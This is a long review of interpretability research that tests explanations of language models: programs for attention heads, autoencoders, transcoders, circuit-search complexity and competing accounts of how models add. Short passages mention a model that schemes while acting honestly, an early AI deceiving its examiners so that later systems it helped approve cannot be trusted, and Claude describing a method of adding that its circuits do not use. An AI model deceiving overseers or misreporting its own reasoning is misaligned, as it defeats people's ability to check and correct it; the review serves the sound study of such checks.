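The paper gives two different averages for the same quantity and does not explain the difference. Its abstract gives a median of at most 70%, which is more consistent with the lower figures. The fit was much worse for BERT's heads than for those of the other models.

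The best program for a head was usually one that Claude had written for a different head. This was true of 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 703 of TinyLlama's 704 (99.9%). Assigning TinyLlama's programs to its heads at random would be expected to match about one head with its own program. Claude's reading of a particular head's data therefore contributed little to the final match. The library works more like a collection of common patterns, and much of the match comes from searching it.

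A program that fits a head well can still compute attention differently from the head. A head in a late layer computes its attention from vectors built by earlier layers, while the program computes it directly from the text. Programs that depend on grammar can also call spaCy, a library that analyses sentences with its own trained models. A measure of such a program's length that includes its constants would have to include those models too. The RASP programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from small transformers are closer to explanations of how the network computes, since each line corresponds to a path through the network.

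### Replacing heads and deleting them

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on the children's stories rose by at least 16%, depending on the model. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, everyday physics and common sense stayed about the same until the researchers had replaced 30–40% of the heads. They conclude that their method can almost completely capture the role of that share of the heads.

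Their control experiments support a weaker conclusion. In one control, they deleted the same heads in the same order by setting each head's contribution to zero. On the stories, replacing heads with programs worked better than deleting them at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, the two methods were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On the questions, the methods were nearly indistinguishable up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. A program for one of these heads may describe its attention correctly, but performance on the questions isn't evidence of that, because the model answers them as well without the head.

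Hayes and colleagues think that the best-fitting heads are largely attention sinks, which attend to a token such as the first one when they have little to contribute. These heads are easy to describe and to remove, so replacing the best-fitting heads first means starting with those for which the test is least informative. Each benchmark also used only 200 questions, so chance alone can easily shift a score by three or four percentage points.

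In another control, the team gave each head a program of the wrong kind, such as a grammatical pattern for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced. This shows that the models are sensitive to attention patterns, but it is a weak baseline for judging the programs, because a wrong pattern makes a head copy the wrong information, which can do more harm than copying nothing. It would be more informative to measure how much the programs improve on giving every head its own average pattern, or on making every head attend to the first token.

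The comparison with deletion is also somewhat uneven, because deletion removes more than the programs replace. A program replaces only a head's attention pattern, leaving in place all the MLP layers and the weights that determine what the head copies and what it writes to the residual stream. In GPT-2, the weights that set attention patterns are a sixth of the layers' weights, so programs for a quarter of the heads replace about 4% of the layers' weights. The experiments still test programs in real language models, and the advantage over deletion in Llama-3B suggests that some programs capture something useful. But Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that no model's heads are fully described, that a substantial fraction of heads have overlaps below 60%, and that many of the high-scoring programs are not very complex.

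### Predicting tokens from counts

Code can also be compared with a whole model's predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, did this with rules that count sequences of tokens in the training data. For the text "the tired dog", one rule looks up what followed those three tokens in the training data. A second rule accepts any token in the middle, and a third drops the middle token and looks up "the dog". If the second rule's pattern occurs 40 times and "slept" follows it four times, that rule gives "slept" a probability of 10%.

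Each rule can keep the token at each of the last seven positions, drop it, or accept any token in its place, which gives 378 rules. Nguyen compared these rules with a transformer of 160 million weights on 22,000 tokens of unseen children's stories. The best rule had the same top prediction as the transformer for 78% of the tokens. Agreement was 79% with a slightly different way of choosing the best rule, and 68% for a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia.

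However, the method picks the best rule for each token after seeing the transformer's prediction. The rules therefore can't replace the transformer, because choosing among them requires its prediction. One rule that can run by itself uses the longest sequence of recent tokens that also occurs in the training data. It agreed with the transformer on only 56.7% of tokens, 21 points less than the full method. Much of that gap comes from the full method choosing rules after seeing the transformer's prediction.

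Nguyen calls the rules a description rather than an explanation, because an explanation would predict in advance which rule applies. The rules are also less compact than they look, because they rely on counts from 480 million tokens of stories, three times the number of weights in the transformer.

The comparison indicates where simple rules might work. Nguyen trained the same transformer five times, with the data in a different order each time, and the rules matched best where the five versions agreed. Some evidence also suggests that such counts correspond to something inside networks. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites earlier work on Meta's OPT models, which found neurons that seem to respond to only a few specific token sequences. But Nguyen expects current language models to go well beyond such rules. Writing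 a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, for example, requires more than matching the text to similar sequences in the training data.

### What "95% of loss recovered" can mean

Most replacement tests on large models use sparse autoencoders rather than Python or counts. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild an activation vector from a small number of active features, which a person or another language model then labels in words. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 to rebuild the residual stream at a single point, five-sixths of the way through the layers.

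When they ran GPT-4 with the rebuilt vectors in place of the originals, the autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss. Yet the loss was no better than that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Both figures describe the same result. They differ because of the reference point in the usual formula:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with stand-in) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

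"Loss with zeros" is the loss after setting the vector to zero. In the residual stream, this erases everything the model has computed up to that point, so the loss becomes very large and almost any stand-in looks good by comparison. Shuffled answers had a similar effect on the scores in causal scrubbing.

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and replacing the output of one of its parts with zeros raises the loss to 12.0. A stand-in that recovers 95% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.5, which raises perplexity from 7.4 to 12.2. Suppose also that training with a tenth of the computing power adds 0.25 to the loss. In this invented example, the model with the stand-in performs only as well as one trained with a hundredth of the computing power.

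Converting a rise in loss into an equivalent reduction in training compute is useful because each further improvement in a language model's loss takes much more computing power than the last, and models with similar losses can be very different. For the attention programs, the 16% rise in perplexity adds 0.15 to the loss, which on the same scale corresponds to training with about a quarter of the computing power. The real fraction could be quite different, since it depends on the model and the text, but a 16% rise is not obviously small.

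A larger autoencoder makes smaller errors but doesn't necessarily explain more. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues note that an infinitely wide one could assign a separate feature to every possible vector. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly but reveal no structure, like the lookup tables in the opening section. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

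The labels introduce further errors, which the 10% figure does not include. In one example, a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" still scored well in an automatic test. A program that used this label would activate the feature far too often. Replacing a feature with its label is therefore a stricter test than replacing a vector with its features.

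### Transcoders and their error terms

An autoencoder rebuilds a vector but doesn't show how the model computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda therefore introduced transcoders in 2024. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, using a wider layer in which few features are active at once. Because it replaces a step of computation, researchers can use it to follow how features in one layer influence those in the next.

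In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of all later MLP layers. They replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder with 10 million features, about 88 of which are active per token. The resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the team used only those on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

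A match of 50% is too low to trace how the model reached a particular answer, so the team built a separate replacement for each prompt. Each replacement adds an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. It also fixes the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The replacement therefore matches the original exactly, but this is no evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that always returned zero would match exactly too, because the error terms would supply the entire output of every MLP layer.

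How much the error terms contribute depends on the measure. The completeness score is the share of each step's input that comes from features or the prompt instead of error terms, weighted by how much the step matters for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt. On one representative prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

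The scores differ because errors enter at every step. If error terms supply 20% of the input at each step, 80% of the influence traces back to the prompt after one step, 64% after two and 41% after four. Cross-layer transcoders get higher replacement scores partly because their routes are shorter. On another prompt, their average route had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders.

Shorter routes can also be misleading. When the model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven steps in which one Copenhagen feature activated the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This is much easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may not be how the model works. To check, they made the same change to the activations in the replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects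 were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction), but the differences grew from layer to layer.

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves out another part of the explanation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The researchers could trace how "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contribute their first letter, but "National" seemed to have little effect, probably because it mainly influences where the model attends. Their method replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and leaves the attention patterns unexplained, while Hayes and colleagues replaced attention patterns with Python programs and left the MLP layers unexplained.

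### Newer scores and what the error terms hide

Open tools have since produced higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a transcoder replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. Those tokens come from the study's own prompts, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary text. It is also not comparable with Anthropic's 50%, which was measured on prompts chosen for their difficulty.

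*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows how error terms can hide a known gap in an explanation. The researchers changed one fact in a model's weights but kept the transcoder trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the new fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Scores for neighbouring facts hardly changed. The transcoder had never learned the edited fact, so the error terms made up for what it missed, and completeness alone would have given little warning of the gap.

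Error terms also matter in smaller circuits. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, circuits of about 100 autoencoder features account for most of how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects, while about 1,500 neurons are needed to account for half of it. But the circuits that researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and the model was severely disrupted when the error terms, which nobody has interpreted, were removed from the residual stream.

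In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that a simple linear formula can predict much of an autoencoder's error from the original activation. If so, the error contains structure that the features systematically miss. Better methods might capture some of that structure, but researchers can't treat the errors as random and expect them to cancel out.

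### Neurons as an alternative to learned features

Researchers adopted transcoders largely because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues found that a model that keeps only its strongly active neurons does worse than one built from transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, reproduced this result, then reversed part of it with a small change. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer, typically a few dozen per token, and trained one linear table per layer to correct the output.

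The corrected neurons reproduced each layer's output less accurately than transcoders did. Yet across several Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the whole model's predictions were closer to the original's with corrected neurons than with transcoders. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems not to affect the predictions. Low reconstruction error, like a high percentage of recovered loss, is a poor substitute for testing the whole model.

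The comparison favours neurons somewhat, because their correction was trained partly to bring the model's predictions closer to the original model's, while the transcoders were tested as published. The correction also adds weights that nobody has interpreted. In Gemma 3 4B, whose vectors are 2,560 numbers long, each layer's table has about 6.6 million of these weights.

Shabalin and Piotrowski have stronger evidence against many of the learned features. They trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points. At a width of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and about half of these closely copied a single neuron. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 counting positive and negative activations separately. In one kind of transcoder, many of the features without a close match had barely moved from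 their random starting values. A program that used a transcoder's features as variables would have mostly different variables if the transcoder were retrained from another starting point, even though the language model hadn't changed.

Transcoders are still better than neurons at detecting specific phrases. The researchers looked for a feature that detects each of 1,500 two-word phrases. In 75.6% of cases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but harder to interpret over their full range of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses the phrase features, so a readable feature may reflect patterns in the text more than how the network works.

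### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Autoencoders and transcoders learn from activations. Sharkey and colleagues argue that this is a limitation, because activations are what a network's mechanisms act on, not the mechanisms themselves. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to split the weights into simpler parts that add up to the original weights, so that the network needs only a few parts for any one input.

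A table with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two simpler tables:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Part P | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Part Q | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the original table and P both give (4, 4), while Q gives (0, 0), so Q can be removed without changing the result. For the input (1, −1), P gives (0, 0) and Q gives the whole answer, (2, −2). Examining single weights would not reveal this, because all four weights in the original table contribute to both answers. Weight-sparse training is meant to produce a similar separation by changing how the network learns, while parameter decomposition leaves the trained network unchanged.

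If the parts add up exactly to the original weights, running all of them together needs no error term. Errors appear when someone removes the parts that don't seem to matter for an input, so the replacement test has to measure the model's loss with only the remaining parts. For the input (3, 1), P gives (8, 8) and Q gives (2, −2), which add up to the right answer of (10, 6), so removing either part changes the result. Even after a clean split, P and Q are still tables of weights, and someone has to work out what each of them does before they can become a program.

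## Whether a short, unique program exists to be found

Every method so far assumes that a network contains a recoverable program. That assumption could fail because several programs fit the same network equally well, finding any of them takes too much computation, or the program is too long to read.

### Two programs in one network

A made-up network shows how several programs can fit. It reads two numbers, a and b, each of them 0 or 1, and has to say whether exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden neurons, and its output is the weighted sum of their activations:

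| Neuron | Output weight | Activation on (0, 0) | On (0, 1) | On (1, 0) | On (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = ReLU(a − b) | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q = ReLU(b − a) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r = ReLU(a + b) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| s = ReLU(a + b − 1) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network's output | | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

An output above 0.5 means yes. An analyst can keep or delete each neuron, which gives 16 possible circuits. Six of them answer correctly on all four inputs, and two of those six have no neuron to spare: p with q, and r with s. These two correspond to different programs:

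```
def by_cases(a, b):    return max(0, a - b) + max(0, b - a)
def by_counting(a, b): return (a + b) - 2 * max(0, a + b - 1)
```

Either pair does the task perfectly with the rest of the network deleted, so an analyst who found only one pair would report it as the network's method.

Neurons p and q can do the whole task on their own, and the network needs s only to cancel r. Deleting one neuron at a time makes this hard to see. The network still answers correctly without p, q or r and fails only without s, which makes s look like the important neuron.

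Even a single circuit can have several readings. Neurons p and q are never active together, so "p or q" and "exactly one of p and q" describe the output equally well on all four inputs. In this case an analyst can use an intervention to decide between them. If the analyst runs the network on (0, 1) and copies in p's activation from (1, 0), both neurons are active and the network still outputs yes, so "p or q" is right.

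Researchers can also start from a program and look for its steps in the network, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity. A program with the single step "exactly one is 1" matches p + q and r − 2s equally well, because the two sums are equal on every input.

A stricter test helps here, because each pair alone outputs 1 for a yes, whereas the network outputs 2. If an explanation has to reproduce the exact output, only the full set of four neurons passes, and the right explanation is that the network uses both methods and adds the results. Researchers can also compare explanations on other virtues, for which *Evaluating Explanations* offers a framework. Simplicity alone would not decide between the pairs, since both have two neurons.

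Either account is enough for some purposes. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) distinguishes types of circuit by what people can do with them. A sufficient circuit reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, so people can use it to predict that behaviour, but deleting it may not remove the behaviour. If someone deleted p and q, the network would still answer every input correctly. To disable every sufficient circuit, they would have to delete at least one neuron from each, for example p and r.

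Trained networks can mislead in the same way. For example, the Clock formula seemed to fit a Pizza network. This ambiguity is mainly a reason to keep looking for other explanations after one passes a test, but nobody can list the alternatives in a larger network.

### The cost of searching

ARC's 432-weight network has 16 hidden neurons and therefore 65,536 possible circuits, which a computer could check one by one. The modular addition transformer has 512 neurons in its MLP layer and therefore about 10¹⁵⁴ possible circuits, which is too many to check, so finding the best one requires a shortcut.

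Adolfi and colleagues worked out which questions about circuits in MLPs can be answered efficiently for every network, treating each neuron as a separate part. They call a question intractable if an efficient method for answering it would also efficiently solve a large family of famous problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

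| Question about a network | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most a given size? | Intractable | Intractable, and probably harder still |
| Is there a set of at most a given size whose removal changes the output? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Is there a set of at most a given size whose activations, copied from another input, bring that input's answer with them? | Intractable | Intractable |
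| How many sufficient circuits of at most a given size are there? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Efficient | Unknown |
| Which sufficient circuit has at least one neuron that it provably needs? | Efficient | Unknown |

Counting the circuits that would pass a test is intractable (fourth row), so an analyst who has found one usually can't tell how many others there are.

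The columns differ because a proposed circuit can be harder to check on all possible inputs than on one known input. An analyst can check one input by running the circuit and the network and comparing their outputs. Checking all inputs requires ruling out any input on which the two disagree, which can itself be a hard search. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why some circuits match a network on a test dataset but fail on other kinds of input.

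Keeping the network shallow or looking only for small circuits does not help. There are about 290 billion ways to choose five neurons from 512, and about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten. The researchers show that, for a network of a given depth, the exponential growth in computation probably can't be avoided. They also considered five kinds of approximation, such as a circuit that exceeds the smallest by no more than a fixed number of neurons, and found that no efficient method can guarantee any of them for sufficient circuits.

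The last row of the table is a compromise called a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output, but it may also contain unnecessary neurons. One way to find such a circuit is to delete neurons in any order until the output changes, then put the last one back.

In the made-up network, deleting p, then q, then r breaks the behaviour only at r, so r is kept and the circuit is r and s, both of which are needed. Deleting r first and then q breaks the behaviour at q. That leaves p, q and s, even though s is superfluous because it has nothing left to cancel. The result depends on the order of deletion, and the method doesn't show when a remaining neuron is superfluous.

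Adolfi and colleagues argue that a well-known automatic method, which removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect, is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. That would explain why such methods give inconsistent results across tasks. Gao and colleagues pruned sparse models, and Huang and colleagues pruned small transformers, using methods that also run in reasonable time, so these methods presumably aren't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in general either.

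### Worst cases and trained networks

These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works on every possible network, including networks built to be as hard to analyse as possible. They don't establish how hard it is to analyse a network produced by training. Finding the best weights for a network is also intractable in the worst case, yet training routinely finds good ones.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that some trained networks may have an internal structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Part of that evidence is that today's search methods have had mixed results, but this could also mean that the methods are searching for the wrong thing. For example, networks trained on modular multiplication seemed disorderly until someone relabelled the numbers, which made the networks' structure obvious.

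Some intractable questions can still be solved in practice. Every question about sufficient circuits on known inputs can be written as a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy the formula. SAT solvers often succeed on large formulas, even though the worst cases are intractable. The same translation isn't available for sufficient circuits that have to hold on all inputs. Researchers are also working on automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

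The complexity results therefore give little reason to expect failure on any particular network. They do show that "the smallest circuit" usually means the smallest one that a particular method found. They also apply only to finding where a computation takes place. Even after a perfect search, someone would still have to describe the neurons it found, and the description might be long.

### Adding by rules of thumb

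Addition is a good test of whether the programs that networks learn are short, because addition can be written as a one-line program, language models do it fairly well, and researchers have published three accounts of how the models do it.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. They gave Llama3-8B short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number is a single token. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to get the answer right.

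Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The researchers call such a rule a heuristic, and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". As a program it would look like this:

```
def answer(a, b, rules):
    score = [0] * 1001
    for applies, favoured, strength in rules:
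        if applies(a, b):
            for n in favoured:
                score[n] += strength
    return score.index(max(score))
```

No single rule has to identify the answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another even results because both numbers are even, a third results ending in 8, and a fourth results from 140 to 165. (Only the first rule comes from the study.) The only number all four favour is 158.

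The code has seven lines, but `rules` is a long list. Each of the four operations has 3,200 important neurons, nearly half of which matter only to that operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to some type of heuristic, counting a match when the prompts that activate the neuron overlapped enough with those the heuristic predicts. The researchers could not recognise a pattern in the other 9%.

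Ablations support the account. Removing all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums it applies to by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other sums. The researchers could also identify the neurons that matter for a particular sum using only the heuristics that apply to it. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number at random from other heuristics.

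Their analysis of mistakes gave a less clear result. They expected sums that the model gets wrong to have too few heuristics, but these had more on average than sums it gets right. The heuristics' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the sums it gets wrong. This explains the failures in general terms, but is far from enough to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

### Adding by rotation

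Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They argue that three models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had studied, add using a form of the Clock, the rotation method that small transformers learn for modular addition.

In their account, a model represents a number as a point on four circles plus a position along a line, a shape they call a generalised helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Adding 36 and 59 means adding their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the sum is at 342°, the position of both 95 and 195, and the line distinguishes between them.

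To test the helix representation, they ran GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on one sum and replaced its activation for a number with the one from another sum. They measured how much this raised the score of the other sum's answer. The real activation raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and the best general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions by 6.13. The helix did worse than that summary on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it misses some of the structure in how the model represents numbers.

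GPT-J's attention heads move the two helices to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But the researchers could not identify how the MLP layers combine two helices into one, the step that does the adding. They suspect the layers use the trigonometric identities from the work on modular addition.

Their account is also longer than the word "rotation" suggests. They fitted a formula to the input of each of 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. Each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, or about 124,000 in all. The fitted neurons achieve roughly 75% of the performance of the real ones. The study covered 10,000 sums, so a complete table of answers would have only 10,000 entries. Many of the formulas are probably similar, so a shorter version may exist, but nobody has written it.

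### Adding along parallel pathways

Ameisen and colleagues traced the same sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They found one pathway that estimates the answer at about 92 and another that computes its last digit. In the second pathway, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to answers ending in 5. Together the pathways give 95. The model seems to have memorised the addition table for single digits, which has 100 entries, or 55 if the order doesn't matter.

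When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, as schools teach. Nothing in the traced circuit matches that description, so asking a model how it computes something can't replace examining its circuits.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The three accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(36° × (a + b − 5)), a reading from the circle with period 10. It equals 1 for sums ending in 5, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and 0.31 for sums ending in 3 or 7. Plotting the neuron's activity would show a rule about last digits, and fitting waves to it would show a rotation. Anthropic's last-digit pathway fits either description. Nikankin and colleagues themselves treat wave-like features as part of the mechanism, and some heuristics rely on those features.

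Researchers still disagree about whether a shared algorithm underlies the rules. If the model first builds a representation of the sum and later neurons all read from it, there is a short algorithm with a noisy implementation. If each neuron instead responds to its own pattern in the inputs, the program is just the list of rules. The ablations don't distinguish these possibilities very well, because in both cases removing the neurons that respond to a particular last digit should mainly harm sums with that digit. Isolating the step that turns two helices into one would be better evidence, but this hasn't been done.

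Both may be true to different degrees in different models. Kantamneni and Tegmark say the Clock could be one of an ensemble of methods, and the helix of the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. All this evidence comes from models that read a number as one token. Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately, so it must also combine them.

None of the accounts reduces to `return a + b`. That line is always correct, but GPT-J gets 19.5% of two-digit sums wrong. A program that explains GPT-J has to reproduce its errors, which seem to depend on the strengths of thousands of separate contributions.

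### How large the tables would be

A language model also stores facts, for which no formula exists. To estimate how much a model can hold, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise it, and the amount it memorises stops growing when the model is full. Other researchers have made similar measurements with made-up facts and with random labels. For a model with one billion weights, their figures imply:

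| What the models memorised | Bits per weight | Total for one billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.78 | 98 megabytes |
| Made-up facts | about 2 | 250 megabytes |
| Random data, in GPT-style models | about 3.6 | 450 megabytes |

The first figure comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). The second is Allen-Zhu and Li's, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports it. The figures vary too widely for any of them to be treated as a universal constant.

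As plain text, the tables would fill about 200 to 900 books of half a million characters each. The model is much larger, at two gigabytes with the usual 16 bits per weight. A program could therefore be a fraction of the model's size and still be far too long for anyone to read.

These are estimates of capacity, and a model may not use all of it for special cases. Morris and colleagues report that once their models were full, the models began to generalise and memorised less about individual examples. The modular addition transformer had room to memorise its full table of 12,769 answers, but training still produced the rotation method. The table takes about 87,000 bits, and even at 0.78 bits per weight the network could have stored it twice.

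A public database can't simply replace a model's own table of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large open database, would take about 1,000 billion weights. If capacity grows in proportion to size, a model with one billion weights could hold about a thousandth of those facts. A program that looked facts up in Wikidata would have access to far more facts than the model, so it might match or beat the model but would not explain which questions the model gets wrong.

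### Code and data

Length may matter less than it seems, because people can understand a program without reading its data. A telephone directory has millions of entries, but the software that searches it can be short. A language model might similarly consist of a modest amount of code and a huge database. An analyst would then study the code and look up entries only when they mattered.

This works only if the two can be separated, as in a conventional database, where someone can change one entry and everything that uses it changes accordingly while the rest stays the same. Anthropic's researchers tested this on a small scale. Claude's feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in scientific citations. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to a year just before the journal began. When the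 researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the rest of the computation used the new feature correctly and the prediction changed to 1998.

The same addition features can also supply an intermediate result. They normally lead the model to answer 9 when it adds 4 and 5, but in "(4 + 5) * 3", signs that another step follows let later parts of the model use the 9 to reach 27. One table shared by many computations is much easier to treat as data than a separate copy for each.

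Other findings suggest that some networks may have no short program to find. Nikankin and colleagues treat each neuron as a row in a table, with a pattern to match and a set of answers to favour. In this view, the table does the arithmetic and the code around it only adds up scores, so an analyst could learn almost nothing from the code about which sums the model gets wrong. Superposition also makes it harder to remove one row, because a neuron may serve several unrelated purposes. Huang and colleagues could not decompile models that fail on longer inputs, perhaps because those networks consist largely of special cases.

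Even in Claude, the table of digit sums is the easy part. Before using it, the model has to detect that a citation, a table of costs or a list of astronomical measurements calls for addition, and select which numbers to add. Anthropic's researchers leave open how it does this across so many kinds of text, and it could use a short general rule or thousands of separate ones.

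## Whether small successes can be extended to larger models

Researchers don't have to explain a model with a billion weights in one attempt. They could start with networks small enough to check and carry what they learn over to larger ones. This bootstrapping argument has four steps:

1. AI systems write explanations of small networks.
2. People check the explanations and learn which methods and which AI analysts they can rely on.
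3. They use those methods and analysts on networks perhaps ten times as large, where they can check less of the work themselves.
4. They check again as well as they can, and continue until they reach the models they want to understand.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, expects knowledge to carry over from one model size to the next. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao thinks that studying an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to create an interpretable GPT-2. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, applied similar reasoning to trust in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He suggested that if researchers can be fairly confident that an early system isn't sabotaging them, they can perhaps be even more confident in the next generation, but immediately added, "Or maybe not."

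Trust is more fragile than explanations when extended from one model to the next. Researchers can test an explanation of GPT-2 directly, regardless of how the work on GPT-1 turned out. But if an early system deceived its examiners, every later system it helped approve is in doubt.

The argument works only if checking an explanation takes much less effort than finding it. Errors also must not build up across the parts of one explanation or from one size of network to the next, and the programs must grow more slowly than the capacity to read them.

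The number of tenfold steps needed to reach a billion weights depends on the starting network. ARC more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights, which is seven to eight steps away. The modular addition transformer, with almost 230,000 weights, is fewer than four steps away, but by ARC's standards nobody has fully explained it. If each step had a 90% chance of producing a sound result, seven steps would all succeed 48% of the time, and four steps 66%. These figures assume that nobody notices a failed step. Researchers who notice one can try again, so reliable checks matter more than a high success rate.

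ARC thinks that explaining a few hundred weights probably has to become "pretty easy" before anyone can fully understand a model with billions. Its 432-weight network is still unexplained, so by this standard the work of extending small successes to larger models has barely begun. ARC published its small networks partly in response to the debate between Gao's view and Nanda's. It hopes the networks will either help researchers learn to explain models of this size easily or show them how large the challenge is.

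### The ambitious case

Gao wants to understand neural networks fully. One of his two main reasons is that different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, so a model that is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, may act just like an honest one. He compares testing behaviour to debugging a program by printing out a few values. Each printout adds a little information, but together they can still be misleading. With a proper debugger, programmers quickly find that they had been making wrong assumptions.

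His other reason is that future AI systems will probably differ a lot from today's. If developers know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

Gao also thinks the field has made measurable progress. In 2022, researchers published a circuit for a simple behaviour of a language model. It contained more than two dozen whole attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and did not attempt to explain the MLP layers. OpenAI's circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity use about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI trained new models to be readable while the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

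According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, which means that no explanation has yet passed the most demanding version of the second step. He therefore wants to make the tests stricter gradually, but he notes that researchers have little incentive to do so, because a more rigorous result can look no more impressive than an older one. Neurons chosen at random from OpenAI's sparse models are also much harder to read than those in the published circuits, so explaining a whole model would be harder than one would expect from those circuits.

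One reader of Gao's post replied that people can't fully understand AI systems, because the systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. A person could look up only the relevant details, but to be certain of an answer, they would also have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change it. A less certain answer might be enough, but the reader thinks even that is hard to get in practice. For example, when researchers remove one part of a network, other parts can compensate.

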